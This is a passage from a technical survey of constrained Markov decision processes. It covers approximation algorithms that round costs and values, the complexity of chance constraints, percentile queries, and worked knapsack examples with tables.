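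$$\left( \frac{Hc^{\max}}{\ell} + 2 \right)^d = \left( \frac{H^2c^{\max}}{\epsilon} + 2 \right)^d.$$

With one constraint and fixed cost tables, putting this number in place of $D$ in the earlier running time gives roughly $H^3S^2A\,c^{\max}/\epsilon$. McMahan and Zhu's general bound is

$$O\!\left( \frac{H^{4d+1}S^2A\,(c^{\max})^{2d}}{\epsilon^{2d}} \right).$$

It is larger because it also covers random costs with infinitely many possible values.

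*Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) uses the same kind of grid for another constrained problem, in which the transition probabilities are uncertain. Its grid has $2H/\epsilon$ points and tracks the remaining budget. In the discounted model, where the exact method could produce infinitely many totals, McMahan and Zhu cut the process off once all later costs add at most $\epsilon$, and then apply the rounded version.

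### How large the costs may be

The rounded version takes polynomial time if $d$ is fixed and $c^{\max}$ is at most a polynomial in the input length. Some limit on $c^{\max}$ is needed unless P = NP. If all costs and the budget are whole numbers, any policy that overspends does so by at least 1, so a policy guaranteed to overspend by at most $\epsilon = 1/2$ stays within the budget. An algorithm that achieved this guarantee in polynomial time for costs of any size would therefore solve Knapsack, an NP-hard problem, exactly.

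A fixed allowance for overspending becomes very strict when the costs are large. McMahan and Zhu's relative version instead lets the agent overspend by a fraction $\epsilon$ of the budget, using the unit $\ell = \epsilon|B|/H$. This version takes polynomial time as long as $c^{\max}$ is at most a polynomial multiple of $|B|$, even if both are very large.

If no cost is negative, this condition excludes nothing, because an action that costs more than the budget can never be part of a feasible policy. The algorithm can ignore such actions and assume that $c^{\max} \le B$. In the driving example, the condition means only that no road uses more fuel than the tank can hold. The recorded totals are multiples of $\ell$ between 0 and $B$, and there are at most $H/\epsilon + 1$ of them. With 100 steps and an allowance of 10%, there are at most 1,001 totals, however large the numbers are.

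With negative costs, an agent may be able to take an action that costs far more than its budget. In the previous section's reduction from Partition, for example, the compulsory cost is −6, items cost up to 6 and the budget is 1. All its totals are even, so letting the agent overspend by 50%, up to 1.5, permits no additional totals. An algorithm that achieved the optimal value with this allowance would still solve Partition.

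In the hard instances of this kind, the budget is a small difference between very large amounts, so rounding errors that are negligible compared with the individual costs are large compared with the budget. McMahan and Zhu conclude that any efficient algorithm with this guarantee needs some limit on $c^{\max}$. In *Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time*, McMahan (2025) applies the same approach to games between several agents. Finding a feasible policy is NP-hard even in two-player zero-sum games, so the algorithms there also give approximate guarantees.

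### Shrinking the budget first

An agent that must never exceed $B$ can run the rounded algorithm with a budget of $B - \epsilon$. The algorithm overspends this smaller budget by at most $\epsilon$, so the true total never exceeds $B$. In the relative version, the smaller budget is $B/(1+\epsilon)$.

This safety weakens the guarantee on the value. The policy is worth at least the optimum for the smaller budget, which may be much less than $V^*$ because the optimal value jumps as the budget changes. In the three-item example with $B = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, reducing the budget to 4.9 lowers the value from 11 to 7.

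Choosing a smaller $\epsilon$ does not help here. Rounding removes less than $H\ell = \epsilon$ from any total, so a true total of exactly $B$ is always recorded as more than $B - \epsilon$. The algorithm therefore rejects every policy that might use up the whole budget. If every policy might do this, the algorithm finds none.

For a single budget, McMahan later avoided this problem with a scheme that rounds values instead of costs.

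### Experiments on random knapsacks

McMahan and Zhu tested their algorithms on one-state processes like the one in their knapsack proof. At each step, the agent may take an item whose reward and cost are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, fixed in advance. They ran 10 trials of the relative version of the rounded algorithm at each horizon.

| Method | Horizon | Budget | $\epsilon$ | Running time |
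|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 15 | 15 | – | About a minute |
| Rounded | 100 | 100 | 0.1 | About 2 seconds |
| Rounded | Up to 100 | 100 | 1 | At most 0.0008 seconds |

The budgets in these timing runs never restrict the agent. Each item costs at most 1, so 15 items can't exceed a budget of 15, nor can 100 items exceed a budget of 100, and the best policy takes everything. McMahan and Zhu chose the budget of 100 to produce as many different totals as possible, so the runs are a fair test of how the work grows, but not of how well the algorithms choose between items.

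The exact method may also not need the minute it took. McMahan and Zhu attribute this time to a running time that grows like $30 \cdot (2^{15})^2$, or about 32 billion, but their own bound of $O(HS^2AnD)$ gives only $30 \cdot 2^{15}$, or about a million. Fifteen items have only 32,768 possible selections, and a computer can check them all in well under a second.

The algorithm ran fastest with $\epsilon = 1$ because it had only one recorded total to track. The unit is then $\ell = 100/H$, which is at least 1 for every horizon tested, so all costs below 1 round down to 0.

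Comparing values is more informative. The rounded algorithm earns at least $V^*$ and the shrunken-budget variant at most $V^*$, so together they bound the optimum even when the exact method is too slow to compute it. For horizons from 10 to 50, budgets of 0.1 and 10 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the two values stayed close even in the worst of the 10 trials. At a horizon of 50, the items cost about 25 in total, so a budget of 10 forces the agent to choose among them.

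McMahan and Zhu also compared both variants with the exact method on shorter horizons. The rounded algorithm matched the exact value in the reported trials, with horizons up to 16, and the shrunken-budget variant matched it in nearly every trial, with horizons up to 14. The larger budget tested was again 10, which rarely mattered because even 16 such items cost only about 8 on average.

Random items of this kind also make it easy to do well with a smaller budget. When there are many items, the agent can nearly always replace one that no longer fits with a slightly lower-cost one, so the optimal value changes in small jumps as the budget shrinks. When the budget is at most a third of the items' total cost, the optimal value is roughly proportional to the square root of the budget, so dividing the budget by 1.1 lowers the value by only about 5%.

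Knapsack researchers consider such instances easy. Pisinger (2005), in *Where are the hard knapsack problems?*, writes that instances with unrelated values and weights are "generally easy to solve", because the large differences between items let an algorithm rule many of them out. With weights of up to 10,000, the best solver he tested took at most 5 milliseconds on average for every type of instance. Larger numbers barely increased the difficulty of instances with unrelated values and weights, but they made most other types harder, including the type in which each item's value equals its weight plus a fixed amount.

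Specialized solvers also discard more possibilities than McMahan and Zhu's method does. *Solving Hard Instances from Knapsack and Bounded Knapsack Problems* (da Silva, de Queiroz and Schouery, 2026) describes a standard step that drops a partial selection if another has at least as much value and no more weight. This works because nothing in a knapsack problem is random, so the agent can always choose the better selection. In a general MDP, chance may decide which of two histories occurs, so the agent needs a plan for both.

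Even with this step, some instances remain very hard. In a benchmark of 3,240 instances with 400 to 1,200 items, a leading solver failed to solve 263 within two hours, all with a weight limit of $10^{10}$. Da Silva and colleagues found that the number of partial selections solvers had to keep was about a tenth of the weight limit, or around a billion for these instances.

McMahan and Zhu's rounded algorithm would still be fast on such instances, since 1,200 items and $\epsilon = 0.1$ give at most 12,001 recorded totals, but its answers would be less accurate. The items in this benchmark have values almost proportional to their weights, so overspending by 10% would add about 10% to the value, and dividing the budget by 1.1 would remove about 9%. The one-state experiments also provide no evidence about processes with random transitions, negative costs or several budgets.

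## Limits on the probability of overspending: chance constraints

An almost-sure or anytime constraint can rule out an action because of a one-in-a-million outcome. A chance constraint is more lenient and allows the total cost to exceed the budget $B$ with probability at most $\delta$. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) gives the example of a research project whose investigators can hire a programmer, travel to collaborators or buy equipment. Each action costs money and has an uncertain result, and the investigators want to know whether some strategy keeps the project on budget with probability at least 0.85.

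The difficulty depends mainly on how much the agent must remember to know whether it has overspent. If a few additional states are enough to track this, the linear program for expected costs solves the problem. If costs are large numbers, computing the exact probability of overspending is hard even for one fixed policy, and finding the best policy is harder still.

### The probability of entering a bad state

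The probability of an event is the expected value of its indicator, a variable that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent must keep the probability of ever entering certain bad states below $\delta$. We can charge a cost of 1 the first time a run enters a bad state and nothing after that. The expected total cost is then the probability of entering a bad state, and the chance constraint becomes an expected-cost limit with budget $\delta$.

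To calculate the probability of entering a bad state, we count only the first visit in each run. If a quarter of runs enter a bad state and each of them visits it three times, the expected number of visits is 0.75, but the probability of entering is only 0.25. We therefore add a yes/no flag to the state to record whether the run has already entered a bad state, which doubles the number of states. The resulting linear program has $2HSA$ variables, $2HS$ flow equations and one budget constraint, so it can be solved in polynomial time. If entering a bad state ends the run, as a crash would, the flag is unnecessary.

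This method needs randomized policies. For deterministic policies, the theorem by Khonji, Jasour and Williams on failure probabilities shows that the problem is NP-hard even with two steps.

To track $q$ events, the state needs $q$ flags, which have $2^q$ combinations. Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes*, show that an agent may need that much memory. In their example, the process moves left or right at random $k$ times, and the agent must then make the opposite choice each time, in the same order, so it has to remember which of $2^k$ sequences occurred.

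They also describe two cases in which the number of events causes no such growth. If the run stops as soon as it reaches any target state, the agent needs no memory. If the sets are nested, each containing the one before it, the agent only needs to remember the smallest set it has visited, and $q+1$ copies of the process are enough.

In a process without a fixed horizon, there may be no best policy to find. Savas, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints*, give an example in which an agent must reach a target with probability 1. Waiting is free, and the move to the target costs 1, discounted by a factor $\beta$ for each step of delay. An agent that moves with probability $p$ at each step has an expected discounted cost of

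$$\frac{p}{1 - \beta(1-p)}.$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, this is about 0.092 for $p = 0.01$ and 0.0099 for $p = 0.001$. A smaller $p$ is always better, but at $p = 0$ the agent never arrives. Savas and colleagues prove that a stationary policy can still come within any $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible cost, and that one can compute such a policy efficiently.

Wagner and colleagues consider an agent that maximizes its probability of reaching one set of final states, subject to a minimum probability of reaching another. An optimal policy exists whenever the problem is feasible. The agent can achieve the optimum by choosing at random between two deterministic stationary policies at the start and following the chosen one throughout.

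### A counter for small costs

If costs are non-negative whole numbers, the state can record the accumulated cost in the same way. The counter takes the values $0, 1, \dots, B$, plus $B+1$ for every total above the budget. A run that goes over budget stays over, so the agent does not need to know by how much.

With $q_h(s,c,a)$ for the probability of being in state $s$ with counter $c$ and taking action $a$ at step $h$, the chance constraint is a single linear row:

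$$\sum_{(s,c,a)\,:\,c + c_H(s,a) > B} q_H(s,c,a) \le \delta.$$

The program has $HSA(B+2)$ variables and $HS(B+2)$ flow equations. The algorithm for anytime constraints deletes the actions that break the budget, but this program must keep them because a chance constraint allows some runs to take them.

For 100 states, 10 actions, 50 steps and a budget of 1,000, this gives about 50 million variables. Raising the budget to a million gives about 50 billion, although the budget is only ten binary digits longer. The method is therefore pseudo-polynomial.

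Xu and Mannor prove the corresponding result for an agent that must reach a reward target with a given probability. They allow negative rewards, so the counter must cover every total between $-HK$ and $HK$, where $K$ is the largest absolute reward. They show that some optimal policy depends only on the state, the step and the accumulated total, though it may have to randomize.

### The three items with a 25% allowance

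In the three-item example with $B = 4$, any two items exceed the budget. Suppose the agent may overspend in at most a quarter of its runs, so $\delta = 0.25$. A run within the budget earns at most 7, and no run earns more than 16. The value is therefore at most

$$0.75 \cdot 7 + 0.25 \cdot 16 = 9.25.$$

To achieve this, the agent always takes item 1, takes item 2 with probability 1/4, and takes item 3 exactly when it has taken item 2. It does not have to remember the random choice separately, because the total cost before step 3 is 6 if it took item 2 and 3 if it did not.

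A Markov policy has to make its random choices independently. If it takes item 1 every time and items 2 and 3 with probabilities $x_2$ and $x_3$, it stays within the budget with probability $(1-x_2)(1-x_3)$, which must be at least 3/4. The best choice is $x_2 = 1 - \sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.225$ and $x_3 = 1 - \sqrt{15/16} \approx 0.032$, which gives a value of $16 - 2\sqrt{15} \approx 8.254$. Taking item 1 less often lowers the value.

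| Policy | Value | Probability of overspending |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 only | 7 | 0 |
| Item 1, and item 2 with probability 1/4 | 8.25 | 0.25 |
| Best Markov policy | 8.254 | 0.25 |
| Item 1, and items 2 and 3 together with probability 1/4 | 9.25 | 0.25 |
| Item 1, and items 2 and 3 separately with probability 1/4 each | 9.25 | 0.4375 |

The last two policies have the same occupancy measure in the original process but differ greatly in how often they overspend, so the original linear program cannot express the constraint.

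The example also shows a weakness of chance constraints, which don't limit how far a run can go over budget. Once a run is over budget, the agent has no reason to economize, so it takes all three items and spends 8, twice the budget. Adding a row to the program that also caps the expected cost at 4 can reduce this overspending. The best policy then takes item 1 alone in 3/4 of runs, items 1 and 3 in 1/12, and all three in 1/6, for a value of about 8.83.

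### Memory makes the achievable outcomes convex

We can plot each policy as a point given by its probability of overspending and its value. As under an expected-cost limit, an agent can mix any two policies by tossing a coin before the first step and remembering the result, so the points that history-dependent policies achieve form a convex set.

For Markov policies, the set need not be convex. In the example, the Markov policy that takes only item 1 gives the point $(0, 7)$, and the one that takes everything gives $(1, 16)$. A quarter of the way from the first point to the second is $(0.25,\ 9.25)$, but no Markov policy with a 0.25 probability of overspending earns more than 8.254.

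For agents with memory, convexity implies that the optimal value is a concave function of $\delta$. Here it is $7 + 9\delta$, so raising $\delta$ by one percentage point adds 0.09. A small change in $\delta$ therefore has a small effect, but a small change in the budget can make the optimal value jump. With $\delta = 0.25$, raising $B$ from 4.9 to 5 lets items 1 and 3 fit within the budget together and raises the value from 9.25 to 12.25.

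Papers on chance constraints often name non-convexity as a main source of difficulty. In *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)* (Geng and Xie, 2019), the decision is a list of numbers fixed before the random outcome is known, and the average of two acceptable lists may be unacceptable. An agent that tosses a coin between two acceptable policies avoids this problem because it does not average their actions. The remaining difficulty is the size of the convex set's description, since the linear program needs a variable for every possible total amount spent.

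Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, ask how much data an agent needs if it does not know the transition probabilities. Their agents track the remaining budget but do not randomize. In the discounted model, with a bounded number of possible next states for each action, about

$$SA\left[\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2} + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\rho^2}\right]$$

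samples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. The resulting policy meets the chance constraint and comes within $\epsilon$ of the best policy that satisfies a slightly stricter test with a safety margin of $\rho$. This result assumes access to a planner that solves the constrained problem for the estimated model, and Lu and Yi do not claim that such a planner runs in polynomial time. Adding a counter to the state does not remove the difficulty of finding a deterministic policy.

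### Computing the probability means counting

Large costs make a chance constraint hard to check even when there are no choices to make. Suppose each of the three items is taken independently with probability 1/2, and the costs are 3, 3 and 2. Simple addition gives the expected total, 4, and the highest total, 8. To find the probability of staying within 4, however, we have to go through the eight combinations. Only the empty combination and the three single items qualify, so the probability is 4/8, or 1/2.

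With $n$ items, the probability is the number of subsets that fit the knapsack, divided by $2^n$. Computing it exactly is therefore equivalent to counting the solutions of a knapsack problem.

Haase and Kiefer express this difficulty using the complexity class PP. A yes/no problem is in PP if a randomized polynomial-time algorithm accepts with probability at least 1/2 when the answer is "yes" and less than 1/2 when it is "no". The probability can be so close to 1/2 that running the algorithm a reasonable number of times may not reveal the answer. PP contains NP and is probably much larger.

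Deciding whether a process without choices or loops stays on budget with at least a given probability is PP-complete. A process with a fixed horizon and a separate table for each step counts as loop-free. The problem is in PP because an algorithm can simulate the process once and accept if the run stays on budget. The hardness proof reduces from the $K$-th largest subset problem, also used in the proof of the result about the commuter.

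Under an expected-cost limit, a Markov policy could serve as an easily checked proof that a good policy exists, but checking one against a chance constraint is PP-hard.

This is less of a problem in practice, because about 18,400 simulated runs are enough to estimate a fixed policy's probability of overspending to within 0.01, with 95% confidence. The estimate is inconclusive only if the true probability is very close to $\delta$. However, simulation does not help choose which of the exponentially many policies to test.

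Processes with loops can be harder still, because they may run for exponentially many steps before they use up a budget written in binary. Haase and Kiefer show that without choices, the problem is then at least as hard as PosSLP, which asks whether a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications, starting from 0 and 1, ends in a positive number. The numbers can be enormous, since starting from 2 and squaring 40 times gives one with more than a trillion binary digits.

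### Hard choices with easy probabilities

Xu and Mannor show by a reduction from Knapsack that choosing a policy can be hard even if the probability for each policy is easy to compute. The agent takes or skips each item in turn. Taking item $i$ earns $v_i$, but the agent avoids a penalty only with probability $2^{-w_i}$. The penalty is so large that the agent can no longer reach its reward target $V$.

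An agent that takes the set $I$ survives with probability

$$\prod_{i \in I} 2^{-w_i} = 2^{-\sum_{i \in I} w_i}.$$

The policy must reach $V$ with probability at least $2^{-W}$, which is possible exactly when some set of items is worth at least $V$ and weighs at most $W$. Randomizing does not help, because a randomized policy's success probability is an average over deterministic policies, and the best of these does at least as well.

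As written, the reduction is not polynomial. Writing $2^{-w}$ as a fraction takes about $w$ binary digits, so a weight of a trillion, which has only 40 binary digits, would need about a trillion digits in the new instance. Restricting the reduction to small weights would avoid this but would not prove hardness, because Knapsack is easy when the weights are small.

Replacing the survival probabilities with $1 - w_i/M$, where $M = \left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2$, closes the gap. If the chosen items weigh $\omega$ in total, then

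$$1 - \frac{\omega}{M} \;\le\; \prod_{i \in I}\left(1 - \frac{w_i}{M}\right) \;\le\; 1 - \frac{\omega}{M} + \frac{\omega^2}{2M^2} \;\le\; 1 - \frac{\omega}{M} + \frac{1}{2M}.$$

One more unit of weight lowers $1 - \omega/M$ by $1/M$, which is more than the largest possible error. A set therefore meets a required probability of $1 - W/M$ exactly when it fits in the knapsack. For weights 3, 3 and 2 and a limit of 4, $M = 64$ and the required probability is 0.9375. Taking item 1 alone gives 0.953, which meets the requirement, but adding item 3 lowers the probability to 0.923, which is too low.

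The reduction shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether some policy meets a single chance constraint. With one budget, the same question is easy for the other three kinds of constraint.

### Chance as an opponent

A process with both choices and large random costs can be harder to solve than one with only one of these features. One reason is that the best action may depend on the total cost so far in an unexpected way. In an example by Haase and Kiefer, the budget is 5 and the first step costs 1 or 3 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a certain cost of 3 and a gamble that costs 1 or 6 with equal probability.

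An agent that makes the same choice regardless of the first cost stays on budget with probability 1/2. It can raise this probability to 3/4 by taking the certain cost after a first cost of 1 and gambling after a first cost of 3, when the certain cost would put it over budget. A complete policy may need a separate decision for each of exponentially many cost totals.

Haase and Kiefer prove that deciding whether some policy stays on budget with a given probability is PSPACE-complete for processes without loops. PSPACE is the class of problems an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP and PP, and most researchers believe it is larger than both.

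A recursive procedure can compute the best probability from any state and total. It tries each action in turn and calls itself for each possible next state and total. Polynomial memory is enough because the procedure keeps only the best result and its calls are never nested more deeply than the number of steps.

The hardness proof starts from a game called quantified subset sum. Two players go through a list of numbers, taking turns deciding whether to include the next one. The first player wins if the included numbers add up to exactly $T$. Deciding whether the first player can always win is PSPACE-complete.

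For example, let the numbers be 3, 2 and 2, with $T = 5$. The first player includes the 3, and the second player decides whether to include the first 2. The first player then includes the other 2 only if the second player left out the first, so the total is 5 either way.

If a fair coin makes the second player's decisions, the agent reaches $T$ with probability 1 only if it reaches $T$ under every sequence of tosses, including the one a perfect opponent would have chosen. Requiring probability 1 is therefore as demanding as requiring the agent to beat a perfect opponent.

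This proves hardness for a total that must equal $T$, but a budget only requires a total of at most $B$, which the agent could meet by including nothing. Haase and Kiefer therefore make success depend on incurring costs. Whenever the agent incurs a cost of $k$, the run ends immediately with a small probability $k/M$, and a run that ends this way succeeds if its total is within the budget. Runs that reach the last state always go over budget. The probability of success is then roughly the total cost divided by $M$, so the agent does best by coming as close to $B$ as possible without exceeding it.

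The problem is hard even with an ordinary threshold such as 1/2. Adding a random first step that sometimes ends the run immediately, either within the budget or over it, can change any required probability to 1/2.

### What this means for almost-sure constraints

The same game strengthens two of the earlier results on almost-sure constraints. The derivations below are not taken from the literature.

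Including a number $k$ uses $k$ of the first budget, and leaving it out uses $k$ of the second. The first budget is $T$ and the second is the sum of all the numbers minus $T$, so a run stays within both only if the included numbers add up to exactly $T$. A feasible policy therefore exists exactly when the first player can always win, which makes deciding feasibility under two almost-sure constraints PSPACE-hard. The reduction from Partition gives only NP-hardness.

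With one budget, feasibility is easy, but finding the best value is also PSPACE-hard. Let each included number $k$ give a reward of $k$ and a cost of $k$, whether the agent or the coin includes it, and let the budget be $T$. No feasible run has a total reward above $T$, so a feasible policy has an expected reward of $T$ only if the included numbers add up to exactly $T$ in every run. McMahan and Zhu's NP-completeness result for processes without randomness therefore does not extend to random transitions, unless NP equals PSPACE.

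Both results also hold for anytime constraints because the costs are non-negative. Both problems are in PSPACE for a fixed horizon, by the same kind of recursion as before.

### Processes with loops

Haase and Kiefer also consider conditions that combine several inequalities on the total cost, such as "at most 10, or between 20 and 30".

| Process | Deciding whether the condition can hold with a given probability | Does the hardness result cover a single budget? |
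|---|---|---|
| No choices, no loops | PP-complete | Yes |
| No choices, loops | In PSPACE, at least as hard as PosSLP | The PosSLP proof uses several inequalities |
| Choices, no loops | PSPACE-complete | Yes |
| Choices and loops | EXP-complete | Left open in 2014 |

EXP is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. EXP-complete problems are proven to have no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas the same claim for NP-complete, PP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems rests on unproved assumptions. The last row also applies to the problem in which the agent must, with probability 1, gain a utility of at least $U$ at a cost of at most $C$.

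The same methods can find the smallest budget that suffices with a given probability. Haase and Kiefer compute an upper bound on this budget and then use binary search. The search tests only polynomially many budgets, so this problem is about as hard as the original one.

### Several probability limits at once

A percentile query consists of several chance constraints, each with its own limit and required probability. Randour and colleagues give the example of a traveller who wants to arrive within a certain time on 95% of trips and keep fuel consumption below some level on half of all trips. A query may also set two limits on the same quantity, such as one limit on travel time for half the trips and a longer one for 95%.

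An agent whose only goal is to satisfy one chance constraint never needs to randomize, but with two constraints it may have to. For example, suppose the agent has two actions, one that always meets the first limit but never the second, and one that always meets the second but never the first. If each limit must hold with probability at least 1/2, the agent must choose each action with probability 1/2.

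For non-negative costs that accumulate until the agent reaches a target, Randour and colleagues extend the counter to several kinds of cost. If there are $d$ kinds and the largest limit is $v_{\max}$, the augmented process has on the order of

$$S\,(v_{\max} + 2)^d$$

states. The total time is polynomial in the size of the original process but exponential in the number of constraints.

The number of constraints matters so much because each may have its own target, and the agent must remember which targets it has reached within the limit. If all constraints share one target, every run ends there and the running time becomes polynomial in the number of constraints. It is also polynomial for a fixed horizon, where each constraint adds only one row to the linear program. The number of different costs still appears in the exponent of the running time, so two limits on fuel are much easier to handle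 than one on fuel and one on time.

If costs may also be negative and there is no fixed horizon, the problem with four kinds of cost is undecidable, even when all the limits must hold with probability 1. Randour and colleagues prove this by using the accumulated costs to represent the memory of a simple computer. The agent can meet the limits exactly when the computer's program never stops, and no algorithm can decide that for every program.

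With discounting, an exact algorithm would have to decide, for example, whether some infinite sequence of zeros and ones has a discounted sum of exactly $t$, and in 2014 nobody knew whether any algorithm could do that. Randour and colleagues therefore give an algorithm that may return "unknown", but only when raising or lowering the limits by $2\epsilon$ could change the answer.

### Ever overspending or overspending at a given step

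Percentile queries put a separate bound on the probability of breaking each constraint. If 5% of trips take too long and a different 5% use too much fuel, then 10% break at least one constraint. A joint chance constraint instead bounds the probability of breaking at least one constraint.

The same distinction applies to a running total. Let $C_t$ be the cost accumulated by step $t$. One can limit the probability of ever overspending, or the probability of being over budget at each step:

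$$\Pr[\,C_t > B \text{ for some } t\,] \le \delta \qquad \text{or} \qquad \Pr[\,C_t > B\,] \le \delta \ \text{ for every } t.$$

McMahan's anytime version of the chance constraint, mentioned in the first section, is of the second kind. The two conditions are equivalent if no cost is negative. They are also equivalent at $\delta = 0$, where both become the anytime constraint.

Otherwise they can differ greatly. Suppose a trip has four legs, and on one of them, chosen at random, a headwind makes the car use more fuel than it has left. A tow truck then refuels it before the next leg. The probability of running out of fuel on any particular leg is 1/4, but the car runs out on every trip.

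In general, the probability of ever overspending is at least the largest of the step-by-step probabilities and at most their sum (Boole's inequality). Limiting the probability of overspending at each step to $\delta/H$ guarantees that at most a fraction $\delta$ of runs ever overspend. With 100 steps and $\delta = 0.05$, only 0.05% of runs may be over budget at any given step. This is much stricter than necessary if the same runs are over budget at many steps. Geng and Xie note that one may divide $\delta$ unequally among the constraints, but that a good division is usually hard to find.

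A linear program can handle either condition with a cost counter. If the limit is on the probability of ever overspending, the counter switches permanently to "over budget" the first time the total exceeds $B$, and the program needs one extra constraint. If each step has its own limit, the counter must keep tracking the actual total, because refuelling may bring it back below $B$, and the program needs an extra constraint for each of the $H$ steps.

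## Keeping the budget and giving up a little reward: approximation schemes for one constraint

McMahan and Zhu's rounded algorithm records approximate costs, so its policies may exceed the budget. The standard FPTAS for Knapsack avoids this by rounding the items' values instead. Its table lists the lowest weight that achieves each total value, rather than the best value for each weight. The table for the three-item example is as follows.

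| Value of at least | 4 | 7 | 11 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

With a budget of 4, the highest achievable value is 7. If the values are large, the algorithm rounds each one down to a multiple of some unit, which keeps the table short. Across $n$ items, this loses less than $n$ units of value in total. The algorithm does not round the weights, so the chosen items still fit the budget.

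In a constrained MDP, the states the agent reaches depend on chance, so it needs a plan for each state it might reach. The early schemes avoided most of this difficulty by restricting the process.

### Short horizons

*Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP*, by Khonji, Jasour and Williams, gives an FPTAS for deterministic policies when the horizon is a fixed constant. The agent chooses each action based on all its past actions and the observations that followed them, and it need not see the state.

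These histories form a tree. Each history determines its own probability and the expected reward and cost of its last action, regardless of what the agent would do elsewhere. Finding a policy therefore means choosing part of the tree, with at most one action after each observation. This is a knapsack problem in which the agent can pack an item only if it has packed the item above it in the tree. An algorithm can solve it by recording the lowest cost for each total reward in a table, and rounding the rewards keeps the table short.

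With $A$ actions, $O$ observations and $h$ steps, the number of items is

$$n = \sum_{t=1}^{h} A^t O^{t-1}.$$

For 10 actions and 10 observations, $n$ is about 100,000 at a horizon of 3 and a billion at a horizon of 5. The running time is polynomial only because $h$ is constant. Khonji, Jasour and Williams point out that a self-driving car may need to plan no more than 10 seconds ahead, but if it chose one of 10 actions every second, the tree would have about $10^{19}$ items.

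When the agent cannot see the state, the horizon must be restricted in some way because, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimal value over long horizons, even without a budget. This hardness result does not apply when the agent sees the state. The scheme also requires non-negative rewards and costs, and it lets the agent stop early, as an underwater glider can by floating to the surface.

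### Processes that branch like a tree

Khonji's later scheme allows long horizons but assumes local transitions: at any time, only a constant number of states share reachable future states. If no states share a future, the process branches like a tree, and the algorithm works backward from the last step. For each state and each rounded value, it records the lowest expected cost of earning that value from there on.

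The rounding unit is smallest at the first step and grows toward the last. With $h$ steps, numbered from 0, and a largest single reward $U_{\max}$, the unit in the simplest version is

$$L_k = \frac{\epsilon\, U_{\max}}{(h-k)(\ln h + 1)}.$$

The sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1h$ is at most $\ln h + 1$, so the errors add up to at most $\epsilon U_{\max}$. The same algorithm can limit the probability of entering a failure state, because that probability can also be computed from the probabilities at the next step.

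The published guarantee is a value of at least $(1-\epsilon)V^*$, which requires $U_{\max} \le V^*$. Khonji argues that no policy within the budget can take an action with a reward above $V^*$, so such actions can be deleted. This argument fails for states that the agent rarely reaches. For example, a reward of 100 in a state reached with probability 1/100 adds only 1 to the value, so a policy within the budget may well collect it. Without a further condition on the rewards, the proof shows only that the loss is at most $\epsilon U_{\max}$.

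If some states do lead to the same later states, the algorithm plans for them as a group. It sets a value for each state in the group and minimizes the sum of their costs. As written, the sum ignores how likely the agent is to be in each state. Suppose the agent is in state $s$ with probability 0.9 and in $s'$ with probability 0.1. Both lead to the same three states, where the agent may take or skip an item.

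| Next state | Probability from $s$ | Probability from $s'$ | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| $y$ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| $z$ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

With a budget of 0.2, the best policy takes the items in $x$ and $y$, for a value of 0.6 and an expected cost of 0.14. Taking the item in $z$ alone also earns 0.6 from either state. The plain sum of the costs from $s$ and $s'$ is 0.6 for the first policy and 0.56 for the second, so the algorithm discards the first. But the second has an expected cost of 0.28, which is over budget, so the algorithm is left with taking the item in $y$ alone, worth 0.46. Khonji gives no separate proof for groups and says only that the proof for trees needs a slight modification, but this example shows that the algorithm needs one too.

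### From a budget on cost to a demand on value

McMahan's 2024 scheme needs neither a short horizon nor a tree. Like the knapsack table, it reverses the roles of reward and cost. The original problem maximizes value subject to a limit on cost, and the reversed problem is

$$\min_\pi\ C^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\pi \ge V^*,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over deterministic policies that may use the whole history. If the original problem is feasible, its best policy satisfies the new constraint at a cost of at most $B$. The cheapest policy that satisfies the constraint therefore also costs at most $B$ and is worth at least $V^*$, so it solves the original problem.

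To solve the reversed problem step by step, McMahan adds a demand $v$ to the state. In the augmented state $(s, v)$, the agent must earn at least $v$ on average from then on. It chooses an action $a$ and also assigns a demand $v_{s'}$ to every possible next state. On average, these demands must cover whatever the immediate reward leaves unmet:

$$\sum_{s'} v_{s'}\, P_h(s' \mid s,a) \;\ge\; v - r_h(s,a).$$

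When the process moves to $s'$, the agent continues from $(s', v_{s'})$. Under an expected-cost limit, the lowest cost of meeting a demand is

$$\overline{C}_h(s,v) = \min_{a,\,\mathbf{v}} \left[ c_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a)\, \overline{C}_{h+1}(s', v_{s'}) \right],$$

where the minimum covers only choices that satisfy the inequality above. After the last step, the cost is 0 if the remaining demand is at most 0 and infinite otherwise. The algorithm does not need to know $V^*$ in advance. It computes the lowest cost for every demand and picks the largest demand that costs at most $B$ from the initial state.

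Assigning a demand to each state restores the independence required for backward induction, because the agent can then minimize each state's cost separately.

The version of the three-item example that begins with a coin toss shows how this works. The table at the start of this section shows that earning 11 costs 5 and earning 7 costs 3. To earn 9 on average, the agent assigns a demand of 11 to heads and 7 to tails, for an average cost of 4. Both outcomes lead to the same state, but with different demands, so the agent takes items 1 and 3 after heads and only item 1 after tails.

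An algorithm could instead assign each next state a share of the budget, but it would then have to round the shares. Under an almost-sure or anytime constraint, even a tiny reduction in the budget can sharply lower the optimal value, whereas rounding the demands does not have this effect.

Some rounding is necessary because the number of possible demands can be enormous. McMahan's bound on the number of values that deterministic policies can have from a given state is

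$$A^{\,1 + S + S^2 + \dots + S^{H-1}}.$$

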